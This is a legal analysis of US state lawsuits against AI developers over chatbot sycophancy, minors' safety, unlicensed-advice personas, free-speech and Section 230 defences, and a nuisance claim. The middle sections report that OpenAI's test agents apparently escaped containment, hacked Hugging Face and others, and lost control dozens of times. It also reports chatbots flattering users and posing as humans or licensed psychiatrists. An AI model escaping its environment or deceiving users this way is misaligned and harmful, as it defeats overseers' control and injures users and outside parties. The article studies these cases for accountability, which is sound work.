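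The research on dependence is suggestive but not conclusive. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, a defence lawyer would point out that participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use, and that the experiment included no children and no group without a chatbot.

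Sycophancy usually does harm indirectly, by confirming a delusion or a bad plan. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations yield more data and paid subscriptions, according to the Miami Herald. That motive would help show that the design was deliberate, but it does not prove injury. The best evidence is probably in the company's own files, since developers routinely give two versions of a model to random groups of users and compare the results. If the more flattering version led to longer sessions and more conversations about self-harm, the state would have stronger evidence than outside researchers could produce.

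Weak age checks and hasty releases differ in that they cause harm indirectly, much as poor data security lets in hackers. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to pursue the hotel group Wyndham for unfairness after hackers had broken into its computers three times, and rejected the argument that only the hackers were to blame. A state could make a similar case against an AI company by showing that its staff had identified a danger, that a standard test would have measured it, and that the company released the model without running the test. If the model then behaved well, the state would need more than a missing test report, because it would have to prove that injury had been likely at the time of release.

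### Harm that users cannot reasonably avoid

A company's defence that users can close a chatbot they dislike is fairly good for adults who know about the risk and have other options. It is weaker for sycophancy, because people are bad at noticing it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more, which makes it hard for users to protect themselves. A clear setting that made the model blunter would help the company's defence, particularly if people used it.

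A companion's human-like manner is easier to see, and most adults want it. They know they are talking to software, and many pay for the experience. An unfairness claim is stronger when the character insists that it is human or urges the user to drop other relationships, as one of Sewell's characters allegedly did. Children are also less able to discount what a friendly machine tells them. Kentucky quotes a health advisory in which the American Psychological Association warns that adolescents may struggle to distinguish simulated empathy from human understanding. To prove that the danger was unavoidable, a state could test whether ordinary teenagers understand the disclaimer after an hour of conversation in which the character has contradicted it.

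A company accused of weak age checks will probably argue that the child lied or the parents failed to supervise. But it is predictable that children will lie about their birth dates. In 2016 a federal judge held Amazon liable for unfairness after children had run up charges in apps without their parents' consent, because parents could not reasonably avoid charges they did not know were possible. Character.AI's parental reports, introduced in March 2025, showed which characters a teenager talked to and for how long, but not what they said. A child could stop the reports by changing an email address. When the television programme *60 Minutes* examined the app in December 2025, after the company had announced a ban on open-ended chats for minors, researchers still got in with a false age and clicked past a suicide-help message. The company's own estimate of how many users who said they were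 adults were actually minors would be even more useful to the state.

Users cannot avoid the results of poor testing either, because they cannot inspect a model before using it. A warning that specified which mistakes to expect and how serious they are might help some adults avoid them, but a general one such as "This model may make mistakes" would not.

### Benefits, and the cost of a safeguard

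Chatbots help a great many people, and some of the benefits are the same features that the states attack. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that a conversation with a companion chatbot reduced adults' loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching videos did. People felt less lonely after each session over a week as well. A week is too short to detect dependence, so these results can be true alongside those of Fang and colleagues. (De Freitas is a business school researcher, not the Character.AI founder.)

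Because of such benefits, a state may lose a challenge to a whole product when it would win a challenge to a missing safeguard. Suppose a companion chatbot has 95,000 adult and 5,000 minor users in one state. Relief from loneliness is worth $40 a year to each user, and 20 minors a year suffer a serious mental health crisis because of the chatbot, at a cost of $150,000 each. The total benefit is $4 million and the harm is $3 million, so the chatbot passes the test. If the court counts only minors, the benefit falls to $200,000 and the chatbot fails badly.

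Now suppose an age check would keep out 80% of the minors and prevent 80% of the harm, or $2.4 million a year, but would also deprive those minors of $160,000 in benefits. If the check costs $300,000 a year, including the annoyance to adults, omitting it saves only $460,000 in total, so the omission is unfair even when the court counts the effects on everyone. If the check costs $3 million because many adults would rather leave than show identification, omitting it is not unfair under the federal test.

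| Practice on trial | Yearly benefit of the practice | Yearly harm | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering the chatbot, all users counted | $4 million | $3 million | no |
| Offering the chatbot, only minors counted | $200,000 | $3 million | yes |
| Leaving out a $300,000 age check | $460,000 | $2.4 million | yes |
| Leaving out a $3 million age check | $3.16 million | $2.4 million | no |

The break-even cost of the check is $2.24 million, or about $22 per user per year. Judges rarely put a dollar value on a child's breakdown, and few would accept that adults' comfort makes up for it. Under the cigarette rule, they might not weigh the two at all. But the lawyers will fight over how to describe the practice, because the result of the arithmetic depends on it. The company will defend companion chatbots in general, and the state should respond that it objects to offering one without a decent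 age check. Even if the age check is too expensive, a cheaper safeguard may not be, such as ending a role-play when the user mentions suicide.

Evidence that a cheaper safeguard existed is therefore very valuable. On the day Sewell's mother sued in October 2024, Character.AI announced a pop-up directing suicidal users to a crisis line, a notice after an hour of use and changes to its model for minors. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove fault, but they often allow them as evidence that the improvements were feasible if the company disputes this. Competitors' products can also show feasibility. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. This will make it harder for a rival with no protections for teenagers to claim that none were feasible.

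The balance differs for the other practices. A companion has to be warm to help a lonely person, but it doesn't have to claim to be human. Flattery pleases users, but the extra subscription revenue counts in the company's favour only if it leads to lower prices or better products. Early release gives people a helpful model sooner, so a state would need to weigh that benefit against the harm that a test could have prevented. A company would struggle to defend skipping a two-day test of responses to suicidal teenagers, but it might be reasonable to skip a year-long clinical trial.

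### Unlicensed medical and legal advice

Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI relies on licensing law. According to Taylor and colleagues, the complaint cites characters that claimed to be psychiatrists with Pennsylvania medical licences and offered users assessments and treatment recommendations. Pennsylvania asked for an injunction against marketing or operating such characters, and the company's answer was due on 1 September 2026. Almost every state has licensing boards that could try the same approach. Kentucky makes a similar allegation in its consumer case, and says the company chose in December 2024 to strengthen its disclaimers instead of banning characters called "psychologist" or "doctor". In August 2025 the Texas attorney general accused Meta and Character.AI of misleading children with mental health claims.

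The choice of unfairness test makes an unusually large difference here. Under the cigarette rule, a licensing statute is itself evidence of public policy, so a state could argue that a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist is unfair without showing that its advice injured anyone. Under the federal test, the state would have to show that the advice led patients to delay treatment or take a dangerous dose, or was likely to. It could gather this evidence by having clinicians grade a large sample of real conversations, and by checking whether users went without professional care as a result. Kentucky cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 12% of teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support, but this figure measures exposure and doesn't show how many teenagers are worse off.

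Whether users can avoid the harm depends on what the chatbot claims about itself. An adult who asks a general chatbot about a rash, and sees that it is software, can still go to a doctor. A user who believes that a licensed psychiatrist has just assessed them has no reason to look for another one. The benefits also differ. Free medical information is valuable to people who cannot afford an appointment, and they would lose it under a ban on all health questions. A false claim to hold a licence does not improve the advice, and a developer can prevent it at modest cost through training or filtering. A state that focuses on the false credential can therefore easily argue that the harm outweighs the benefits, and it can add a deception count.

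States have given less attention to legal advice. The FTC's deception case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", ended in 2025 with the company paying $193,000 and being barred from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a human lawyer. An unfairness case over bad legal advice would need clients with measurable losses, such as a missed filing deadline or an eviction that a competent lawyer would have prevented. Those losses are often easier to measure than emotional harm. Nevada and Utah have passed laws on the use of chatbots for mental health, so they don't have to prove under a general statute that the practices those laws cover are unfair.

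## Public nuisance and harm to people who are not customers

An AI model can also harm people who have never used it, even before its developer releases it. Consumer law fits these cases poorly because legislatures wrote it for sales and advertisements, and a company attacked by someone else's AI may not have bought anything or read any marketing. Several states, including California and Florida, have therefore added public nuisance claims, which are much older and do not require the victim to be a customer.

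### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The California Attorney General says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

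OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI said it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident. California alleges that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign health databases, and one on OpenAI's own systems. Both accounts could be true, since similar attacks can differ greatly in seriousness.

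On 3 August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* lists the signatories, all Republicans. They told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, that a court could punish it for failing to preserve records, and that it must protect its staff from reprisals. Alabama, one of the 15, subpoenaed OpenAI three weeks later. Eight of the 15 are now suing OpenAI, including Florida, which sued before the attack.

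### Whether a test is "trade or commerce"

UDAP statutes apply only to business dealings of some kind, and the wording varies.

| State | Where the practice must occur |
|---|---|
| Florida | in advertising, offering, providing or distributing a good, service or thing of value |
| Montana | in trade or commerce, including any that indirectly affects people in the state |
| Arizona and Iowa | in connection with the sale or advertisement of merchandise, which includes services |
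| Kansas | in connection with a consumer transaction |
| California | in business, with no sale required |

ChatGPT easily meets these tests in most states, even for people who use it for free. The Florida Attorney General's Office argues that OpenAI provides the service in exchange for money or valuable data. An internal experiment is much harder to fit under these tests, because nobody could buy the experimental agents and Hugging Face was not harmed as OpenAI's customer. Similarly, a drug company whose laboratory leaked a chemical into a river would probably break environmental law, but few lawyers would call the leak an unfair sale of medicine.

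A state can reply that testing is a step in making a product for sale. This is true, but the same argument would cover almost everything a company does. The argument is stronger if the test served a particular product, for instance by helping OpenAI decide which safeguards to put in the next version of ChatGPT.

California relies heavily on its allegation that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. If those statements were false and mattered to customers, the state has an ordinary deception claim, with the failed test as evidence. But a deception claim protects people who are not customers only indirectly, because OpenAI could stop the deception by deleting the statements without making Hugging Face any safer.

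An unfairness claim addresses the danger itself, and there is a helpful federal precedent. Neovi ran a website that let users create and send cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's unfairness case, although many of the victims had never dealt with Neovi. The precedent is harder for a state to use against OpenAI, because OpenAI was running an experiment, while Neovi did the damage through a service it offered to the public.

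Iowa's separate count on the testing of autonomous agents will face this problem. Its statute requires a connection to a sale, lease or advertisement, so the state will probably have to link the tests to something OpenAI advertised to Iowans. Showing that the tested models shared a fault with those on sale would help. Iowa would also have to show harm to consumers. People whose accounts or data the agents exposed would be better examples than a hacked AI company, which is not a typical consumer.

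### California's suit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and for-profit arms, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Unlike Florida and Texas, California did not name Altman as a defendant.

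The complaint makes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The ban on unlawful practices makes the law unusually flexible, because the state can base its claim on a breach of almost any other law. The law also covers single acts, so California does not have to prove that OpenAI was repeatedly careless in its testing.

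California does allege a pattern, however, claiming that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes these as escapes from containment. That may not be the same thing, since an agent could disobey an instruction without leaving the test environment. A court would need to know how many of the incidents involved agents reaching an outsider's computer, what they did there and how quickly OpenAI noticed. Eighty failures that OpenAI caught within minutes would be much less alarming than ten it learned about from the victims.

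The state says it cannot answer these questions because OpenAI has obstructed its investigation. It alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. A lawsuit gives California stronger tools because a judge can order OpenAI to produce its incident records and punish the company if it refuses.

The penalties for the incidents themselves could be tiny. At $2,500 each, 80 violations would cost OpenAI $200,000. The total would be far higher if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement about security. But the more important remedy is probably abatement, an order to remove the danger, which could cost much more and change how OpenAI runs its tests.

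California also has an AI safety statute, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. It fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because its reporting rule on loss of control covers incidents that cause death or bodily injury. The complaint's caption cites only the two older laws. The case was still at an early stage on 5 December, 19 days after the filing. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

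### Florida's suit and the motion to halt new models

Florida's complaint of 1 June has ten counts: four under the state's UDAP statute, two for negligence, two for defective design and failure to warn, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance. The nuisance count covers harm to both users and non-users. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, whose victims did not agree to its terms of service.

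On 2 July OpenAI moved the case to federal court. In one of the UDAP counts, Florida accuses OpenAI of collecting young children's data in ways that the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids, and OpenAI argued that this made the whole case federal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida called the move "preposterous". It had expressly disclaimed any federal claim and cited the federal law only to show that the conduct was unfair under Florida's own statute. It also pointed out that most of its allegations did not concern children's data, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

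The federal court sent the case back to state court in September, holding that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law. It also declined to apply complete preemption, the rule that a few federal statutes turn any overlapping state claim into a federal one, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The dispute took about ten weeks and decided only which court would hear the case, but the ruling lets other states cite federal children's privacy rules in their own complaints with less fear of having the case moved away from a local judge and jury.

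On 28 September Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT, stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, and change its human-like manner, including its use of the first person. The state cites the Hugging Face attack and several other incidents, including attempted hacks of US government websites. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the attorney general says OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology.

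Florida's cleverest argument is that OpenAI has publicly supported the kind of limits the state wants. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote. The argument is rhetorically effective but legally weak, because OpenAI has called for rules that cover the whole industry, and a company can sensibly support those while objecting to limits that apply only to itself.

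The motion also has a more technical weakness. Florida's complaint, filed a month before the July attack, criticises OpenAI's safety testing of ChatGPT but does not ask the court to halt the development of new models. Judges are reluctant to grant relief that the complaint does not request, although Florida could amend it. The state must also show that it is likely to win, and the evidence about children on ChatGPT supports an order about their use of it much better than one about unreleased models in California. The court had apparently not ruled on the motion by early December.

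### What makes something a public nuisance

Public nuisance began in medieval England as a crime against the Crown, typically blocking a public road or river. American courts later applied it to polluted water, unsafe buildings and stores of explosives. The usual modern definition, from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. A state generally has to prove:

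- that the right belongs to the public, such as the right to clean water or safe streets
- that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, given how useful the activity is
- that the defendant caused the interference or contributed substantially to it

Some courts also require that the defendant controlled the cause of the harm when the harm occurred. States define public nuisance differently. California requires harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people, while Florida describes a nuisance in its complaint as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". Because a definition that broad can cover almost anything, judges tend to look for limits in earlier cases.

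A private person can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special kind of injury, but a state does not need to have been injured, and it can sometimes sue before any harm occurs. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous waste site in the village of Wilsonville and dig up the waste because the site was very likely to contaminate the area, even though the operator had government permits. A closed test environment that repeatedly leaks is a reasonable modern parallel, though the village had better evidence than California has shown so far, including expert testimony about the soil under the site.

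### Lead paint and opioids

The most encouraging precedent for California is *People v. ConAgra*. Ten cities and counties sued companies that, directly or through their predecessors, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it poisoned children. A trial judge ordered three of them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make homes safe. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability but limited it to homes built before 1951, because there was too little evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes after that. The parties settled for $305 million in 2019.

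The companies argued that they had lost control of the paint decades earlier, and that landlords who let it peel were to blame. The court ruled that liability depended on whether the companies had helped to create the hazard, and found that their promotion was a substantial factor in it. It also found a public right to housing that does not poison children, even though each home is private. The plaintiffs had to prove that the companies promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing of the danger, not just that they sold a dangerous product.

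Rhode Island's supreme court had reached nearly the opposite result in 2008. It threw out a jury verdict against lead paint makers because they no longer controlled the paint when it hurt children, and because private injuries, however many, do not amount to a violation of a public right.

Oklahoma's supreme court took a similar view in a 2021 opioid case. A trial judge had ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for contributing to the state's addiction crisis through misleading marketing. The supreme court reversed by five votes to one, holding that Oklahoma's nuisance law does not cover the making, marketing and selling of lawful products. It reasoned that selling a product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer usually has no control over a product after selling it, and that nuisance liability could last forever. The court also thought that legislators should decide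 how to deal with the crisis.

Other courts have split over opioids, partly because their state laws differ and partly because the defendants did different things.

| Court | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California trial court, Orange County, 2021 | drug makers won | the counties did not show that the marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions |
| Federal trial court, San Francisco, 2022 | Walgreens lost | its pharmacies filled suspicious prescriptions without adequate checks |
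| Ohio Supreme Court, 2024 | pharmacy chains won | a state product liability statute bars nuisance claims over the sale of products |
| Federal appeals court, West Virginia case, 2025 | distributors lost | the state's nuisance law can cover the distribution of opioids |

The Ohio ruling removed the basis for an award of about $650 million. The West Virginia ruling revived a case that the distributors had won at trial. It is also favorable to the state's attorney general, who is now suing OpenAI. States have also begun to win nuisance cases over software. Tom's Hardware reports that New Mexico obtained a $567 million abatement order against Meta in August 2026.

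### How the AI claims compare

California's case is far stronger on control than the lead paint and opioid cases. OpenAI chose which models to test, built the environment and decided how closely to watch it. Its lawyers could argue that the company had lost control by the time the agents attacked Hugging Face, but a factory owner could make the same argument about a boiler that exploded. Courts that require control usually ask who ran the dangerous activity, and OpenAI clearly ran this one.

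Oklahoma's reasoning about control is much weaker for ChatGPT, because OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone overnight, while a pill maker cannot change a pill already in a patient's cupboard. But OpenAI does not control what a user does after a conversation. A developer that lets people download its model has the least control, because it cannot update the copies or see how people use them. It would have a strong defence in Rhode Island or Oklahoma.

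Causation would also be easier for California to prove. Plaintiffs in the opioid cases had to trace harm from a sales pitch to a doctor, then to a patient and often to a street dealer. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke in themselves, and computer logs may record each step. Florida's nuisance claim depends on what a suicidal person or a gunman decided to do. In private suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it is not liable when criminals use factual information from a chatbot, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Florida would need conversations showing that ChatGPT did more than supply facts, for example by encouraging the attack or helping to plan it after the user had revealed his intentions.

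In the same suits, OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product. That is a useful defence to a claim of defective design, but a judge who accepted it would have less reason to accept the argument that nuisance law should not regulate products. OpenAI can still make both arguments, since defendants may plead alternatives.

The product argument threatens Florida's claim more than California's. Florida asks the court to declare that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution" of ChatGPT is a public nuisance, which is very close to what Oklahoma's supreme court refused to do. In 2001 a Florida appeals court also dismissed a suit in which Miami-Dade County sought safer designs from gun makers, because the county was trying to regulate firearms through the courts. Florida's trial judges generally have to follow that decision unless another of the state's appeals courts disagrees. An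 order about how ChatGPT talks and when OpenAI may build its successor looks a lot like regulation. California's nuisance claim is about an activity on OpenAI's own computers, so it resembles a traditional case about a leaking factory.

California's hardest problem is showing harm to a public right. Breaking into one company's systems is normally a private wrong, and Hugging Face can sue for its own losses. The state therefore alleges a threat to every computer or network connected to the internet. The alleged attacks on widely used code and public information websites support that claim better than the Hugging Face attack does, because many people depend on that code and those websites. California also argues that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. But they already pay to protect themselves from ordinary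 hackers, so the state's argument would be stronger if it showed how much OpenAI's agents have added to that cost.

OpenAI can also fairly argue that testing whether models can hack is reasonable. Developers run these tests partly to learn which safeguards are needed before release, and they may have to remove some safeguards to find out. A ban on such tests could leave the public less safe. As with age checks, the state has a better case against a missing precaution than against the whole activity. It could ask for an outside inspection of the test environment, round-the-clock monitoring by staff, and a rule that tests stop after any escape. Florida's request to halt new models until independent safeguards exist is much harder to justify, unless the state can show that narrower precautions would fail.

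Abatement addresses a danger that still exists, so OpenAI may also argue that it has already repaired its test environment and has nothing left to abate. California alleges that people have identified more attacks since July, but an attack identified in September could have happened in June. The dates of the 80 incidents may therefore matter more than their number, because one escape after the repairs would be better evidence of a continuing nuisance than 79 earlier ones.

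## Defences: free speech and platform immunity

Federal law may protect an AI company even if a state proves everything that its consumer or nuisance law requires. The company could invoke Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that others provide, or the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Social media companies have already raised both defences against state attorneys general. Section 230 looks like a poor defence for a chatbot, while the First Amendment could defeat some of the states' demands and barely affect others.

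### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 after two defamation cases. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a newsletter it carried, because it had little control over the contents and no reason to know they were defamatory. In 1995 a New York court held that another service, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post because it removed some offensive messages. Services that moderated posts therefore faced more legal risk than those that did not. Under Section 230, a website can delete some posts and miss others without becoming liable for the ones it missed. The statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

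In *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court listed what a company must show to use the defence:

- that it provides an "interactive computer service", such as a website or app that many people can reach
- that the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of information
- that somebody else provided the information

An online chatbot probably meets the first condition. The other two are much harder for an AI company.

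### Claims about a product's design

Massachusetts accused Meta of designing Instagram to make teenagers use it compulsively, through constant notifications, endless scrolling, posts that disappear after a day, and rewards that arrive unpredictably. Meta answered that choosing how and when to show posts is a publisher's job, and that none of these features could be addictive without posts to show.

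The court unanimously rejected Meta's argument in April 2026. The judges reasoned that Congress took the word "publisher" from defamation law, where publishers are liable for the harmful content they spread. A claim therefore treats a company as a publisher only if it blames the harm on the content. Massachusetts alleged that the features kept teenagers on the app whatever the posts contained, so Section 230 did not apply. Section 230 also did not protect Meta's weak age checks or its assurances that Instagram was safe, since those assurances were Meta's own words.

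Eric Goldman, a law professor and prominent defender of Section 230, argues in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts and may have eliminated it there. He has a point, because a good lawyer can describe many complaints about posts as complaints about a platform's features. But courts still dismiss claims that plainly depend on what users wrote. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit alleging that Facebook posts had incited violence against Rohingya people in Myanmar, according to *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (Mealey's, 2026).

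A federal judge in California, who is handling thousands of suits against social media companies, drew the line differently. She generally let the states' claims go ahead, but held that Section 230 bars some claims about features Meta uses to publish posts. Meta appealed immediately. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the appeal in August 2026 without deciding whether she was right (*People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and gives no right to avoid a trial, so Meta has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. The digital rights group EFF objects that services with less money than Meta will also have to pay to fight such lawsuits, and may delete users' posts to avoid them.

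The Massachusetts judges, by contrast, had allowed an early appeal, reading Section 230 as a right to be free of litigation. They cited a 2021 Texas Supreme Court decision that read it the same way. OpenAI may therefore get an early ruling from a higher court if it raises the defence in Texas.

Other judges have let states' cases continue. A Utah judge refused to dismiss the state's suit against TikTok in November 2024 (KPCW, 2024), and a California judge tentatively did the same in February 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). The clearest example of a pure design claim is a 2021 Ninth Circuit case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Parents alleged that the filter encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously fast, and the court let them sue because it was dangerous even if nobody posted the result.

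### Text that a model writes

A chatbot's dangerous answer is content, so an attorney general who sues over it can't rely on the Massachusetts court's reasoning about design. But to claim immunity, the company still has to show that somebody else provided the content. It could argue that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user asked for the answer. Character.AI could add that users created many of its characters.

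These arguments conflict with the statute's definition of a content provider, which covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Suppose a user creates a cruel boyfriend character with a two-line description, and the character later tells a 14-year-old that nobody would miss her. The company's model wrote that message. Courts ask whether a company contributed materially to what made the content unlawful, and it is hard to think of a more material contribution than writing it. The company would have a better argument if the chatbot had only copied a passage from a website that the user asked it to find.

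No appeals court is known to have settled the issue. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes three rulings from a federal trial court in California. In 2024 the court held that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. But in *Forrest v. Meta* and *Bouck v. Meta*, it held that a platform might lose protection if its AI enhances or revises content such as advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge in *Bouck* had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and that the decision does not bind other courts. An ordinary chatbot does far more than revise an advertisement, so a plaintiff should have an easier case against one.

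AI companies have shown little confidence in the Section 230 defence. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not claimed it in the suit by Sewell Setzer's mother, and that the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content. According to Semafor, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework." OpenAI could still raise the defence later, but the states would quote his remark.

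### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

A company that loses on Section 230 can still win on the First Amendment. The law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out in *Massachusetts High Court* (2026) that the judges in the Massachusetts case had not decided whether Meta has a free-speech defence. According to Communications Daily's *Court Dismisses Section 230 Claim in Utah Social Media Law Case* (2024), a federal judge held in July 2024 that Section 230 did not bar a Utah law limiting design features on minors' accounts, because the law applied regardless of what content the features spread. The same court later blocked the law on First Amendment grounds.

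An AI company that raises a First Amendment defence must show that the model's output is speech, that someone has a constitutional right to say or hear it, and that the state's claim would restrict it. Even then, the state can argue that the restriction is allowed, for example because the speech is fraudulent.

The leading case on the free speech defence is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit by Sewell's mother. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) lists product liability and wrongful death among the claims. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Legal Newsline reported that she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words "strung together" by a language model are speech, and suggested that the technology may differ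 from books, films and video games. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death* quotes her as "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

Conway therefore left the question open, and the case settled before a higher court could answer it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory and says that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. In a brief urging an early appeal, FIRE (2025) also argued that AI is now an essential tool for communicating and finding information. AEI, a conservative think tank, also criticises the ruling in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025).

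The critics are probably right that courts will eventually treat most chatbot output as speech. If it were not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and the millions of people who ask them about politics would have no constitutional objection. But treating the output as speech would not have ended the *Garcia* case, because the First Amendment does not protect all speech.

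Other rulings on AI have mostly avoided the question. Two days before Conway's decision, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites the case as evidence that courts will apply ordinary defamation law to a model's statements. That law already includes First Amendment limits, so a judge can protect the developer without deciding what a language model's output is. In July 2026 a Delaware judge put off deciding the novel issues in a suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, according to Claims Journal (2026). Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. A chatbot's account of its own design is very weak evidence, since it could be another false statement.

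### Whose speech it is

A language model has no constitutional rights, so the company must rely on its own free speech rights or its users'. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself by choosing which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether this would still be true if the platform left the choice to AI. A developer that writes detailed rules for its model's views and manner has a stronger argument that the output is its own expression than one that trains and releases a model without such rules.

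The more a company claims an AI model's words as its own speech, the harder it becomes to argue that somebody else provided them, as Section 230 immunity requires. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to TikTok, whose algorithm had recommended a dangerous challenge to a 10-year-old girl who died attempting it. As Mass Law Blog explains, the court held that Section 230 did not cover the recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech.

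The company can avoid this problem by relying on its users' right to receive information, which does not depend on who wrote it. Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert that right. This is probably the best free speech argument for chatbots in general, because an adult who wants a frank answer about drugs or religion has an interest in getting it even if no human wrote it. The argument is less convincing when the user is a child whom the chatbot is urging to die.

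Courts have faced similar cases with human speakers. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her suicidal boyfriend to kill himself. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide because it was too broad, but upheld a ban on assisting suicide. These were criminal cases, but they suggest that a state can act against a chatbot that pressures a particular vulnerable person to commit suicide, though it can't forbid every conversation in which a chatbot discusses suicide sympathetically.

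### Three kinds of order

The strength of both defences depends on what the state asks the court to order.

| Order | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stop making false claims about the model | no defence, because the claims are the company's own | weak defence, because misleading advertising is unprotected |
| Change a design feature | weak for chatbots; courts disagree about social media | depends on how much lawful speech the change blocks |
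| Control what the model may say | weak, because the model wrote the text | strong, unless the order covers only speech a state may punish |

An order against false advertising is the safest from a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court has held since 1980 that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so OpenAI has no constitutional right to exaggerate its human oversight in advertising. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as commercial. In 2002 California's supreme court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, even though they concerned a political controversy. By that standard, a claim on OpenAI's website about its safety testing could qualify, but Altman's predictions about the future of humanity are much closer to political opinion.

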